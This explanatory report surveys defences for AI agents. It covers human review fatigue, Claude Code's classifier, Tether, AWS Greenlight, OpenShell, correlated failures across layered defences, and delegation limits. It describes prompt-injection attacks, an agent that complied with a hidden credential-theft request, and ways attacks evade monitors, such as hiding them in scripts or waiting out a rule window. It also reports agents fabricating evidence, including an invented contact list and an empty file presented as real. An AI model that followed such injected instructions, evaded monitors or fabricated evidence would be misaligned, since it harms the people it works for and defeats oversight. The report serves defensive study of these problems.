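With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's catch rate for dangerous actions falls to half by the 50th review and to a fifth from the 65th onward. Turan applied this fatigue curve to a deliberately difficult set of 125 actions, with a language model scoring the ambiguous ones for risk. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when the system sent only the 64% it scored as riskiest. This result follows from the assumed curve and does not measure how real people behave. The curve also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even at the start of a session. Still, the result shows how sending more actions for review can make a system less safe.

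### Protecting reviewers' attention

The simplest remedy is to ask people for approval less often. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. This figure doesn't measure whether people examine the remaining prompts more carefully, but they would have more time for each one.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they refuse. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers, because overloaded reviewers tend to keep up by reading less. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, which leaves reviewers free for irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact ones.

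An organisation can also test its reviewers by planting known errors among the requests. For example, the invoice office could add a few fictitious invoices with the wrong account number, make sure none can be paid, and count how many the bookkeeper catches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error might lead to a break, a change of task or more training. They admit that this tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results to judge performance.

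They also suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. The bookkeeper could write down the expected amount from the purchase order, then compare it with the proposed payment. Agents could present related actions together, such as all of one supplier's invoices, so that the bookkeeper can spot a duplicate. Reviewers should have no stake in approving the work, and nobody should reward them for the number of approvals. They should also do some of the work unaided, to keep the skills they need to judge it. These ideas come mostly from older research on automation and decision-making, and there is less evidence on how well they work for people supervising agents.

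One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a long task. Practice may help with both, but Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

### Using a model as the reviewer

Some developers now use a language model as a partial substitute for human approval because it does not tire after many prompts, as a person can. In Claude Code's auto mode, most harmless actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, go ahead without review. A classifier built on a language model checks the rest in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about any action the first stage flags. If the classifier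 blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask a person.

The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving something, and removes tool results because they may contain injected instructions. As a result, the classifier cannot distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

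The classifier makes two extra checks when a coordinating agent delegates work to a sub-agent. It checks the task before the handoff, because the coordinating agent's instruction will appear in the sub-agent's context as if it came from the user. It then checks the sub-agent's actions before the results go back, in case something the sub-agent read misled it. If the second check finds a problem, the coordinating agent still receives the results, with a warning attached.

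On 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as having the user's consent. In the invoice office, for example, it might treat "please sort out Ash's invoices" as permission to change Ash's account number.

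In the trial with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. Adding a person who behaved like these testers would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%, or 943 commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This second comparison is weaker because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

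Attacks designed to exploit weaknesses can get past the classifier more often than ordinary dangerous commands. The safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it protects. The 720 failed injections against Anthropic's coding agent came from a separate test by the company Trajectory Labs. Auto mode was on, but only 0.09% of attacks succeeded with it off, so the result is weak evidence of how much protection the classifier adds. In the same test, OpenAI's model-based reviewer reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

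A model-based reviewer is not guaranteed to catch the next harmful action, so it cannot replace a reference monitor. It may also share the agent's blind spots, and Reid and colleagues warn that an agent trained on a model judge's scores may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the example with 10,000 actions an hour, a reviewer with Anthropic's earlier error rates would wrongly block about 40 harmless actions and miss one or two harmful ones every hour. Anthropic says auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

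### Consent for irreversible actions

Many security practitioners conclude that other controls must replace human review of each action, and the engineers behind Azure SRE Agent take a similar view. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from the Black Hat security conference, predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands. Anthropic has put most of its effort into limiting what agents can do, partly because many users cannot judge the technical commands they would have to approve.

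People can also start the harm. In an internal Anthropic exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions with a hidden request to steal credentials. The agent complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Asking the employee for approval might not have helped, since they already believed the task was legitimate. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's file and network access would reliably stop such an attack.

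Reid and colleagues would keep human review for irreversible and high-impact actions, and give every agent a named owner who is accountable for it. They point out that nobody can punish an AI system or hold it answerable for what it does. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to override them, though this does not mean that people must approve every action.

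The disagreement is partly about what approval is for. If it is meant to detect dangerous commands, the testers' results strongly support relying on software. But the danger was visible in those commands themselves, and a bookkeeper may know things that no software has recorded, such as that a delivery arrived damaged or that a supplier's director has just left. Approval also makes someone responsible for the decision, though this means little if that person had 16 seconds to decide and saw only the agent's own description.

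The two positions are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear. The invoice office can let software enforce the limits on routine payments, and require the bookkeeper's consent to change an account number or pay a new supplier. These requests are rare enough for the bookkeeper to phone the supplier each time. The office can also hold approved payments until the end of the day, which gives the bookkeeper a few more hours to notice a mistake and cancel. Holding a message helps only until it goes out, so someone has to check confidential records before an agent sends them outside the office.

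## Systems that join the defences

Each defence has a weakness that another can cover, so the three can divide the work. Isolation closes every route to the bank except the one the monitor checks, which makes the monitor unavoidable. Verification shows that the monitor's rules have the consequences people wrote down, which may not be exactly the ones they intended. People set the rules and judge cases the rules don't cover, such as whether a new supplier is genuine. NVIDIA similarly describes its sandbox OpenShell as a way to separate an agent's behaviour, the definition of its policy and the enforcement of that policy.

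Three systems from 2026 roughly divide the work. Tether is a research prototype that checks what commands actually do, AWS Greenlight is a commercial service for writing and checking rules, and OpenShell is open-source software for running agents.

### Running a command before allowing it

A check on the command `python match.py` cannot show what the script will do, and once the script has run, it is too late to refuse it. *Tether*, which researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities published in November 2026, describes a way around this. The system runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system, works out what the command did, and only then decides whether to make the effects real:

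1. The command starts in a temporary layer on top of the real files. It can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer. A proxy holds any outgoing network request.
2. Tracing software records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system whenever it opens a file, writes to one or connects to a server.
3. A component called Isolate condenses these calls, which may number in the thousands, into a short list of abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet` (sending a file to a server).
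4. A policy written in Lean checks each abstract action against the security labels of the files and servers involved. If it allows them all, Tether copies the changes to the real file system. If not, Tether discards them.

Tether can't hold network requests until the end of the trial run, because a program usually needs the reply before it can continue. Instead, it checks everything the command has done so far and forwards or drops the request at that point. If a script sends a permitted request and then does something forbidden, Tether can discard the script's file changes but cannot recall the request. Likewise, it cannot undo a payment that the policy has allowed.

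The policy used in the tests has two labels: confidentiality, which rises from public through internal and sensitive to secret, and integrity, which is either trusted or untrusted. Tether tracks these labels for every file and server and for the agent's context. If a command prints a file where the agent can read it, the context takes the join of its own label and the file's. If a command only copies the file, the copy inherits the file's label, but the context's label doesn't change because the agent has read nothing. An agent can therefore move a secret file without limiting what else it can do.

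System calls do not show which bytes went where, so if a script reads one file and later writes to another, Tether treats this as a transfer of data between them, even if the script wrote something unrelated. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing a real transfer among the calls Tether traces.

### The same upload, allowed and then refused

In the paper's main example, a company lets an agent post status reports to GitHub. It also has a sensitive inventory, `servers.csv`, which the agent may read for local checks but must not send outside. In simplified form, the rule is:

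```
on uploadNet(file, server):
    allow if label(file) ⊑ Public, otherwise deny
```

The agent then proposes three commands:

| Step | Command | Label of `report.txt` afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload `report.txt` to GitHub | Public | Allowed |
| 2 | Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Sensitive | Allowed |
| 3 | Upload `report.txt` to GitHub | Sensitive | Refused |

The first and third commands are identical, so a monitor that judged each command only by its wording would have to treat them alike. Tether refuses the third because the copy in step 2 changed the file's label. The rule still works if the agent copies the inventory over the report through a temporary file, because the label follows each copy. The rule allows the agent to copy a public template into a new file and upload it.

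The researchers tried to write the same rule for other systems. OpenShell's rules can limit which files an agent reads and which sites it contacts, but cannot connect the contents of an upload with the file they came from, so they allow all three steps. Dogwood, a language from AWS for rules about sequences of tool calls, keeps a log of past events but no labels on files. A Dogwood rule therefore has to describe the route the data took. One rule catches a single copy, and catching two copies in a row needs another. If m kinds of action can copy data, covering every route of up to k copies takes this many patterns:

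```
m + m² + … + mᵏ
```

Three kinds of action and up to four copies give 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and a sequence with a fifth copy would not match any of them. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent had read the inventory, but it would also block the harmless template. Dogwood's rules also cover only the previous 24 hours by default, so an agent could evade them by waiting.

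Tether's own developers made this comparison, using an example that suits labels. Dogwood's strength is enforcing rules that depend on past actions. It can count actions, which *Tether* lists among its future extensions, so the Tether prototype could not yet enforce the office's rule of one payment per invoice. However, InfoQ (2026) warns that Dogwood's policies are meaningless without an event log that the company can trust.

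### What the proofs about Tether cover

The test policy has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions, which is too much for anyone to check reliably by reading. The researchers therefore specified seven properties the policy should guarantee and proved them in Lean. One is that if the agent's context contains no data labelled secret at the start of a run, none enters it later. Another is that no data reaches a server on the blocked list. A third is that an agent that has read sensitive, secret or untrusted data cannot gain administrator rights.

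A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them. The proofs hold for any starting labels and for runs of any length, whereas Agenra's analyser could search only up to eight events. If a property is false, the model instead looks for a sequence of actions that violates it, and Lean confirms the violation.

However, the proofs cover only abstract actions. If Isolate missed a copy, the new file's label would be too low, and the policy would correctly apply its rules to the wrong label. Software can copy a file in many ways, such as through a chain of programs or a direct transfer inside the operating system's kernel. The researchers therefore generated random sequences of file operations whose correct labels they knew, carried out each operation by a randomly chosen method, and checked that Tether produced the expected labels and decisions.

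The researchers also had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get past the monitor on ten tasks, five that involved stealing a file and five that involved changing a protected one. The first version of Tether let 40% of the attacks succeed. One cause was that Isolate did not track hard links, which give an existing file a second name. The third version let none succeed. Ten tasks are too few to show that no gaps remain, but each gap the researchers found had a definite cause that they could fix. Failures in a model-based monitor are harder to fix, because changing the prompt may stop one attack but not a similar one.

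The proof is in Lean, but the trusted base also includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing software, the temporary file layer, the network proxy and Isolate.

### How many attacks are within Tether's reach

The researchers tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena has software-engineering tasks in copies of production systems. The agent did only its assigned task in the harmless runs but also pursued a harmful side task in the attack runs. The researchers replayed the recorded commands inside Tether's sandbox. They then gave the same runs to an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode, the model-based reviewer, running on Claude Sonnet 5, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

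| Benchmark | Monitor | Attack runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto mode | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
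| | Auto mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Auto mode could not detect attacks hidden inside scripts, and it sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run. But on LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy missed only two attacks and interrupted about a third as many harmless runs as Tether did. Someone who mainly wants few interruptions might reasonably choose it for that kind of work, although it is not guaranteed to catch future attacks.

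Tether blocked 74 harmless runs. In 57 of them, the agent edited a protected file or contacted an outside server when the task didn't require it, and the researchers consider those refusals correct. The other 17 came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens every file, including secret ones. If only these 17 count as mistakes, the false-alarm rate falls from 4.7% to 1.1%.

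The 100% applies only to runs in which every action happened in the foreground and Tether could trace and interpret it. The researchers left out runs that needed services they could not imitate and runs they could not replay to the end. They also left out these kinds of run from the main test:

| Kind of run | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena | What Tether can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm lies in the content, such as malicious code added to a file the agent may edit | 28.2% | 22.1% | Nothing, since no label or flow rule is broken |
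| The run uses background programs or databases | 36.3% | 71.5% | Block the action or ask a person, without tracing what happens inside |

The paper does not specify whether these are shares of all the runs that could be replayed or only of those outside the main test. They therefore can't be used to work out what proportion of all attacks the 100% covers, but the excluded share is clearly not small.

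Blocking every background program and database connection would also interfere with routine work. The invoice office probably keeps its supplier register in a database, so the stricter policy would block the payment agent's ordinary lookups or send each one to a person. The researchers give no false-alarm rate for this policy.

The published rates may also be better than a new user would get. A language model drafted the test policy, and the researchers revised it after running it on benchmark recordings until it no longer blocked too much harmless work. They set each task's labels from the task description and used no information about the attacks, but they had still tuned the shared rules on the test data. The tests also replayed recorded agents, which cannot react to a refusal. The results therefore do not show whether an agent would finish its task after a refusal or look for another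 route, so they give no safe success rate. Outside the tests, Tether would need a way to inspect encrypted web traffic, which the prototype can do only for imitation servers.

### From company procedures to enforced rules

Tether's policy took expert work, and most companies have no experts in Lean. AWS Greenlight, still in preview, is meant for them.

In the invoice office, Greenlight's language model would draft rules from the payment procedures, security standards and tool-call logs. A solver then looks for conflicts between the rules and, according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, for combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action. One such combination would be permission to edit the supplier register and permission to pay registered suppliers. Staff would approve the rules after seeing which past calls they would have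 blocked.

Either a gateway or Strands Box enforces the approved policy. The gateway is a server that relays the agent's tool calls and refuses any that the policy does not allow. Strands Box is an open-source sandbox that uses Dogwood. Pogorelec explains that both run outside the harness, so the agent cannot change the policy. Once the agents are running, staff can send the service recent records, and it proposes updates for staff to approve.

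The gateway shows why the defences must be used together. AWS states that enforcement applies to all tool traffic routed through the gateway, so it does not cover traffic that takes another route. The office therefore also needs execution isolation that makes the gateway the only destination the agent can reach.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, promotes Greenlight by calculating that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops leaves about a 35% chance of success, according to *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026). The figure is closer to 36.8% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task. But a policy can stop only the errors that break a rule. If the payment agent picks the wrong invoice from a pile of approved ones, the gateway will let the payment through. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports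 that AWS describes automated reasoning as proving or disproving statements with 100% certainty. That certainty applies to statements about the rules, not to whether the agent does its task correctly, which is what Garman's figure estimates.

The industry analyst Frank Dickson, in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), thinks the real advance is that Greenlight checks the rules themselves before they reach an agent. The solver considers every order in which an agent might call its tools, and rules can depend on what has already happened in a task. He also praises AWS for documenting the limits precisely:

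- The analysis assumes that tools report truthfully. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof does not cover the mistake.
- A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another. In the invoice office, a block on "Ash Ltd" might not apply to "Ash Limited".
- The permission check covers the gateway that the customer names, and does not confirm that the agent cannot reach a different one.
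- Some questions have no conclusive answer.

Dickson also objects more broadly that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. In many companies, the real policies are known only to a few long-serving employees or depend on exceptions that nobody has recorded. He advises customers to run new rules in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked, to give each rule a named owner, and to check the assumptions attached to every "verified" result. He would keep a person involved in any irreversible action until the rules have proved reliable.

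Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda, points out that a finance department can set a limit on refunds, but an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers needs a person to interpret it. He also expects that security, legal and finance staff will have to agree on the rules first, which a solver cannot do for them.

### A supervisor outside the sandbox

NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes a system that puts more emphasis on the running agent. Each agent works in its own sandbox, where the kernel limits its access to files and the network. The limits also apply to code the agent writes and any programs it starts. All network traffic leaves through a supervisor, a separate program outside the sandbox that checks each request against the policy. The supervisor can interpret ordinary web requests and MCP calls, so it can let an agent read from a service but not write to it.

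The supervisor also holds the real credentials. It adds a credential to a request only after checking that the agent may contact the server and use that credential there, much as the proxy does in Azure SRE Agent. A central gateway manages many sandboxes and lets teams have their own policies and permissions. It differs from Greenlight's gateway, which relays tool calls.

According to NVIDIA, the policy engine checks each action's requesting program, destination, method and path. The invoice office could let its accounting program send a POST request to the bank's `/payments` path but refuse the same request from a script the agent had just downloaded.

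When the policy blocks something an agent needs, the agent can propose a policy change. OpenShell's prover checks the proposal against a limit the office has set. If the new rule exceeds that limit, the prover returns an example of a request that the rule would allow but the limit forbids. The bookkeeper then gives or refuses final approval.

This route is convenient, but the proposal comes from an agent that may have read a malicious invoice. The agent's stated reason could be a paraphrase of the attacker's text. The prover's example is more reliable evidence, because the solver derives it from the two policies without using the agent's explanation. The bookkeeper should base the decision on this example and on whether the job needs the access. If no limit exists, the prover can compare the proposal only with the old policy, which every proposed change exceeds.

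The makers have published very different amounts of evidence:

| System | Isolation | Verification | People | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | Disposable file layer and network proxy | Seven properties of the policy, for runs of any length | Write the policy and labels | Tests on 1,934 recorded runs, random testing and a trial with an attacking agent |
| AWS Greenlight | Gateway or Strands Box | Conflicts and dangerous combinations in the rules | Approve the rules and later updates | Descriptions of the method and its limits, and customers' plans |
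| OpenShell | Sandbox and supervisor | Whether permissions stay within a set limit | Set limits and approve changes | Open-source code and a description of the design |

Pogorelec names Delta Air Lines and the mortgage-software company LoanLogics as future users of Greenlight but reports no results. AWS has long used automated reasoning in its own cloud, which is good evidence that the solver works on access rules but little evidence of how often a language model drafts the right rule from an office's procedures. NVIDIA's product page also gives no test results, although anyone can inspect OpenShell's code. Published rates of missed attacks and false alarms exist only for Tether, which companies cannot yet buy.

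### Whether layers multiply protection

An office that uses all three defences might expect their strengths to multiply. Suppose isolation misses 5% of attacks, the monitor misses 10% and the reviewer misses 20%. If an attack has to get past all three, the calculation seems simple:

```
0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001 = 0.1%
```

Multiplying the layers' failure rates suggests that one attack in 1,000 would succeed. This is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

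Now suppose that 2% of attacks are invisible to all three layers. The individual miss rates stay the same, so isolation's 5% consists of these 2% and another 3% that it misses for reasons of its own. The total becomes:

```
invisible to all three:    0.02
missed by coincidence:     0.98 × (0.03/0.98) × (0.08/0.98) × (0.18/0.98) ≈ 0.00045
total:                     ≈ 0.0204, or about 2%
```

About 20 attacks in 1,000 now succeed, nearly all of them because of the shared blind spot, although tests of each layer alone would give the same results as before. Adding a fourth layer that missed 10% of attacks, including the same 2%, would leave the total at about 2%. If the layers missed attacks independently, the fourth layer would cut the total from 0.1% to 0.01%. Shrinking the blind spot from 2% to 1% would roughly halve the total.

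The three miss rates do not determine the combined miss rate, which would be zero if no attack got past all three defences and 5% if every attack that got past isolation also got past the other two. An attacker who finds an attack that all three miss will use it again, and can then choose what share of attacks gets through.

There is little direct evidence on how often defences for agents fail together, but Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers allows a rough check of two of them, human review and a classifier. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall. If the two defences had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, but they refused only six. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Most likely, some commands were easy for both the testers and the classifier to recognise as dangerous, while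 others were hard for both. This had little effect on the total here because the testers caught so few commands anyway. It would matter more with a better reviewer, whose main value lies in catching what the software misses.

### Causes the layers share

The most obvious shared cause of failure is one wrong specification. Suppose the office's rule requires an approval and a registered supplier but does not protect the register. The sandbox opens the route that the rule permits, the solver proves that the monitor follows the rule, and the approval screen shows the bookkeeper a compliant payment. All three work as designed, but the office still pays a fraudster. For a related product, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) states that the quality of the results depends on how well a policy is defined. NVIDIA's reference design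 can add enforcement in separate network hardware, which might survive a flaw in the kernel, but hardware that loads the same policy will repeat the same mistake.

A rule and its test can also come from the same records. If Greenlight's model drafts a rule from old tool calls, and the office then tests the rule on those calls, the rule may copy a bad habit that the test doesn't reveal. An office that used to pay small invoices without approval might get a rule that permits this, and a preview showing that the rule blocks nothing unusual. To find the mistake, somebody would have to compare the rule with what the office wants, ideally someone who did not supply the records.

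A mislabelled source is harder to notice. In *Tether*'s test policy, any file or server without a label counts as public and trusted. If the office forgot to label its incoming mail, hidden text in an invoice would be treated as trusted, and so would every copy of it. Context isolation that used the same labels would let the planning agent read the text. The monitor would let it influence a payment, and an approval screen might show the bookkeeper the word "trusted". The seven proofs would still hold, because they cover what happens to labelled data, not whether the labels are right. Treating unlabelled sources as untrusted would be safer, but it would cause more false alarms until somebody labelled them.

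Human reviewers can also cause the defences to fail together if they rely on the monitor's verdict. The reviewer's 20% miss rate might come from a test in which reviewers worked without the monitor. In the office, the bookkeeper sees only payments that the monitor has passed, perhaps marked "verified". If the mark made the bookkeeper miss 80% of the harmful payments, four attacks in 1,000 would succeed instead of one, even with no other blind spot. A heavy workload would have a similar effect, because a tired reviewer is more likely to accept the monitor's verdict. The office can hide the mark until the bookkeeper has checked the payment against the purchase order.

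The layers come closest to independence when they rely on different facts. If a clerk calls the supplier on a number from an old contract, that check does not depend on the invoice, the labels or the rulebook, so it could catch a fraud that the other layers had missed. The call would not help if the clerk took the number from a register that an agent could edit.

An office can also measure shared failure directly by sending the same planted attacks through each layer of a test system separately, with the other layers switched off, and counting how many get past all of them. If none of 150 attacks does, a true rate of 2% is unlikely, since it would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Confirming a rate as low as 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks. These would have to differ in more than wording, because 3,000 versions of the same hidden line would mostly test the same weakness.

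## Extending guarantees from one agent to a network

Suppose an engineer gives each agent in the invoice office its own rule and makes sure that it always keeps it:

- The mail-reading agent reports what an invoice contains without changing anything.
- The planning agent orders a change to the supplier register only if the mail-reading agent has reported one.
- The payment agent changes the register only on the planning agent's orders, and pays only registered accounts.

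An invoice from Ash arrives with the hidden line about a new bank account. The mail-reading agent reports the change, the planning agent orders it, and the payment agent updates the register and pays the fraudster. All three agents follow their rules, but the office loses the money because no rule requires anyone to check whether the change came from Ash.

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warn in an August 2026 report that such failures often take several rounds of interaction to develop, so short question-and-answer tests tend to miss them. One of their examples involved no attacker. In the AI Village, a public experiment, models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. That agent, a Claude Sonnet model, created an empty file with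 the list's name instead of saying that there was no list. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. The four agents spent four days looking for the list while people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Creating an empty file would not have broken any ordinary access rule.

### Ten trillion combinations

The obvious remedy is to check the whole office at once, by examining every combination of states its agents could be in. Suppose each agent has 20 possible states, such as "waiting for an invoice" or "holding an unapproved payment". Two agents have 20 × 20 = 400 joint states. Ten agents have:

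```
20¹⁰ = 10,240,000,000,000 ≈ 10 trillion
```

If ten agents each have 20 possible states, a program that checks a million combinations a second would need about 118 days to check them all. An eleventh agent would multiply that by 20, to about six and a half years. Good checking tools skip combinations that can never occur and group similar ones together, so the real search is often much smaller. But 20 states per agent is a drastic simplification, since an agent's context can hold almost any text, and messages in transit and shared memory add more states.

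Testing has the same problem, and Reid and colleagues add that agents may behave differently each time they start from the same state, so testers have to repeat every run. In their review, Dantas and colleagues found no approach that met all five of these requirements: scaling to large systems, never certifying an unsafe plan, never rejecting a safe one, capturing what people meant and leaving the agents useful.

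### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists have used a way around this problem since the 1980s. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers check each part separately but write down what it needs from its neighbours. The usual notation is:

```
⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩
```

If the surroundings of part M satisfy the assumption A, then M ensures the guarantee G. To use this result in a real system, engineers must also show that the guarantees of M's neighbours imply A.

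If an agent has 20 states and five more are enough to describe what it assumes about its neighbours, checking that agent alone covers at most 20 × 5 = 100 combinations. Checking ten such agents separately covers at most 1,000 combinations, whereas checking them together could cover 10 trillion. Separate checks also require comparing each agent's assumptions with its neighbours' guarantees.

In the invoice office, the assumptions and guarantees might look like this:

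| Agent | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Mail-reading | Nothing about the other agents | Its report matches the invoice |
| Planning | A reported change of account comes from the supplier | Any change it orders comes from the supplier |
| Payment | The register starts out correct, and any change ordered comes from the supplier | Money goes only to suppliers' own accounts |

The planning agent's guarantee covers what the payment agent assumes about changes. But the mail-reading agent's guarantee does not cover what the planning agent assumes, because a report can match an invoice even if a fraudster wrote the invoice. Comparing guarantees with assumptions reveals this gap before any invoice arrives and shows where to fix it. The office could close it with the temporal-logic rule that forbids changing an account before a clerk has confirmed the change with the supplier. The payment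 agent's assumption would then depend on the clerk and the software that enforces the rule, not on the other two agents.

A language model cannot give a guarantee of this kind by itself. For example, a guarantee that its report matches the invoice fails if the model misreads a digit. Engineers therefore need guarantees that the harness can enforce whatever the model writes, such as "the mail-reading agent sends only one of eight permitted values".

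Agents' guarantees can also depend on each other. Suppose the planning agent never sends the same invoice twice as long as the payment agent's list of paid invoices is correct, and the list stays correct as long as the planning agent never sends an invoice twice. These guarantees can be combined without circular reasoning if the list starts out correct and each agent relies only on what the other has done so far. The first failure would then have to come from one agent while the other had made no mistakes, which the guarantees rule out.

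The same argument fails for liveness properties. If the planning agent is guaranteed to send an invoice once the payment agent reports that it is ready, and the payment agent is guaranteed to make that report once it has an invoice, both can wait forever without violating either guarantee.

### A formal model of the host and its tasks

Engineers also need a model of how agents hand work to one another. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) proposes one that covers both MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which lets them delegate to other agents.

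In their model, a host agent interprets the user's request and looks up suitable agents and tools in a registry. It then splits the job into subtasks and draws a graph of which ones must wait for others. It sends the subtasks out and combines the results. A separate task lifecycle model follows each subtask through 11 states, including "ready", "in progress", "failed", "retry scheduled" and "completed". Even ten subtasks have about 26 billion combinations of states, although the lifecycle's rules exclude many of them.

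Allegrini and colleagues wrote 16 properties for the host and 14 for the lifecycle, in a temporal logic that considers every way a run could unfold. `AG` means "at every step of every possible run", and `AF` means "every possible run eventually reaches". Four of the host's properties, slightly simplified, are:

```
AG (request -> AF response)
AG (invoke(agent) -> validated(agent))
AG (invoke(task) -> completed(every task it depends on))
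AG (response -> invoked(every task))
```

If the office's graph makes "pay" depend on "bookkeeper approves", the third line forbids payment before approval. But none of the 30 properties specifies what the graph must contain. A language model creates the graph, and if it leaves out the approval step, the host can pay the invoice without approval and still satisfy every property.

Some of the properties also conflict when a task fails permanently. For example, if a damaged PDF makes "read invoice" fail, the host is never allowed to start "pay", which depends on it. The host must eventually respond to the user, but it is not allowed to do so until it has started every task. The host could avoid the conflict by drawing a new graph, but no property requires this. A model checker, which searches a model for violations, could find such a conflict, but Allegrini and colleagues do not report running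 one.

The model also assumes that outside agents are validated correctly. Even a correctly validated agent can later read a poisoned invoice. Another property requires every call to an outside agent to get a response eventually. The host cannot make another company's agent answer, so this property is an assumption about that agent, though the host can treat silence as a failure after a time limit. Finally, the running code must be shown to match the model, and Allegrini and colleagues leave deriving models automatically from code to future work.

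### Authority that shrinks with each delegation

Some guarantees can cover a whole tree of agents without a search through its joint states. If no agent can give another more authority than it has itself, then creating more agents cannot increase what the tree may do. *L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that works this way. Because the harness is written in Lean, many of the paper's proofs are about the code that runs.

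1. A person writes a grant for the first agent, called the root. The grant lists its permissions, such as which folders it may change and which servers it may contact.
2. When an agent asks to create a child, the harness looks up the parent's grant in a ledger that ordinary agents cannot change. It refuses any request that goes beyond the parent's grant.
3. When the child starts, the harness creates a token for each permission in its grant. Every operation on files, the network or other programs needs a token, so an agent without the right one cannot make the call.

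In the invoice office, a root agent with access to the mailbox and the bank could create one child with only the mailbox and another with only the bank. Neither the first child nor any agent it created could get access to the bank, however persuasive the hidden line was.

The theorem proves that every descendant's permissions lie within the root's stored grant combined with each ancestor's own branches (lines of work in the version-control system Git) and mail permissions. The researchers include a counterexample showing that the stored grant alone is not a valid limit, since a child can receive access to its parent's own branches, which the grant does not list. The theorem does not keep a descendant within every ancestor's permissions, because a grandparent may later give a grandchild something the parent lacks. It also stops applying once a person changes a grant partway through.

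The harness lends out computing budget in a similar way. If an agent with 100 model calls lends 40 to one child and 30 to another, it has 30 left, so the total stays at 100. The proof covers one round of lending, and extending it to a whole run would need further work.

The trusted base includes the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, six small files of C code, the ledger and the person who writes the root grant. A check during the build, rather than a proof, prevents agents from forging tokens. The argument does not cover an agent permitted to run commands outside the sandbox. Eisenach and colleagues also state that they have no safety theorem for a whole session.

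These limits can make agents less useful. On 37 command-line tasks with three attempts each, L3M solved 41.7% when agents could run shell commands and 27.0% when they had only tools whose effects the harness could undo or had limited in advance. Claude Code solved 59.5% using the same model with its permission checks off. The permission limits explain only part of that gap, because L3M's developers had not tuned their harness.

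Giving a child less authority also does not limit what it can persuade another agent to do. By default, an L3M agent may write to its ancestors. The child that reads the mail has no access to the bank, but it can tell the root that Ash has a new account, and the root could act on this with its own authority, which is the confused deputy problem again. However, L3M stops siblings from writing to each other unless their grants allow it.

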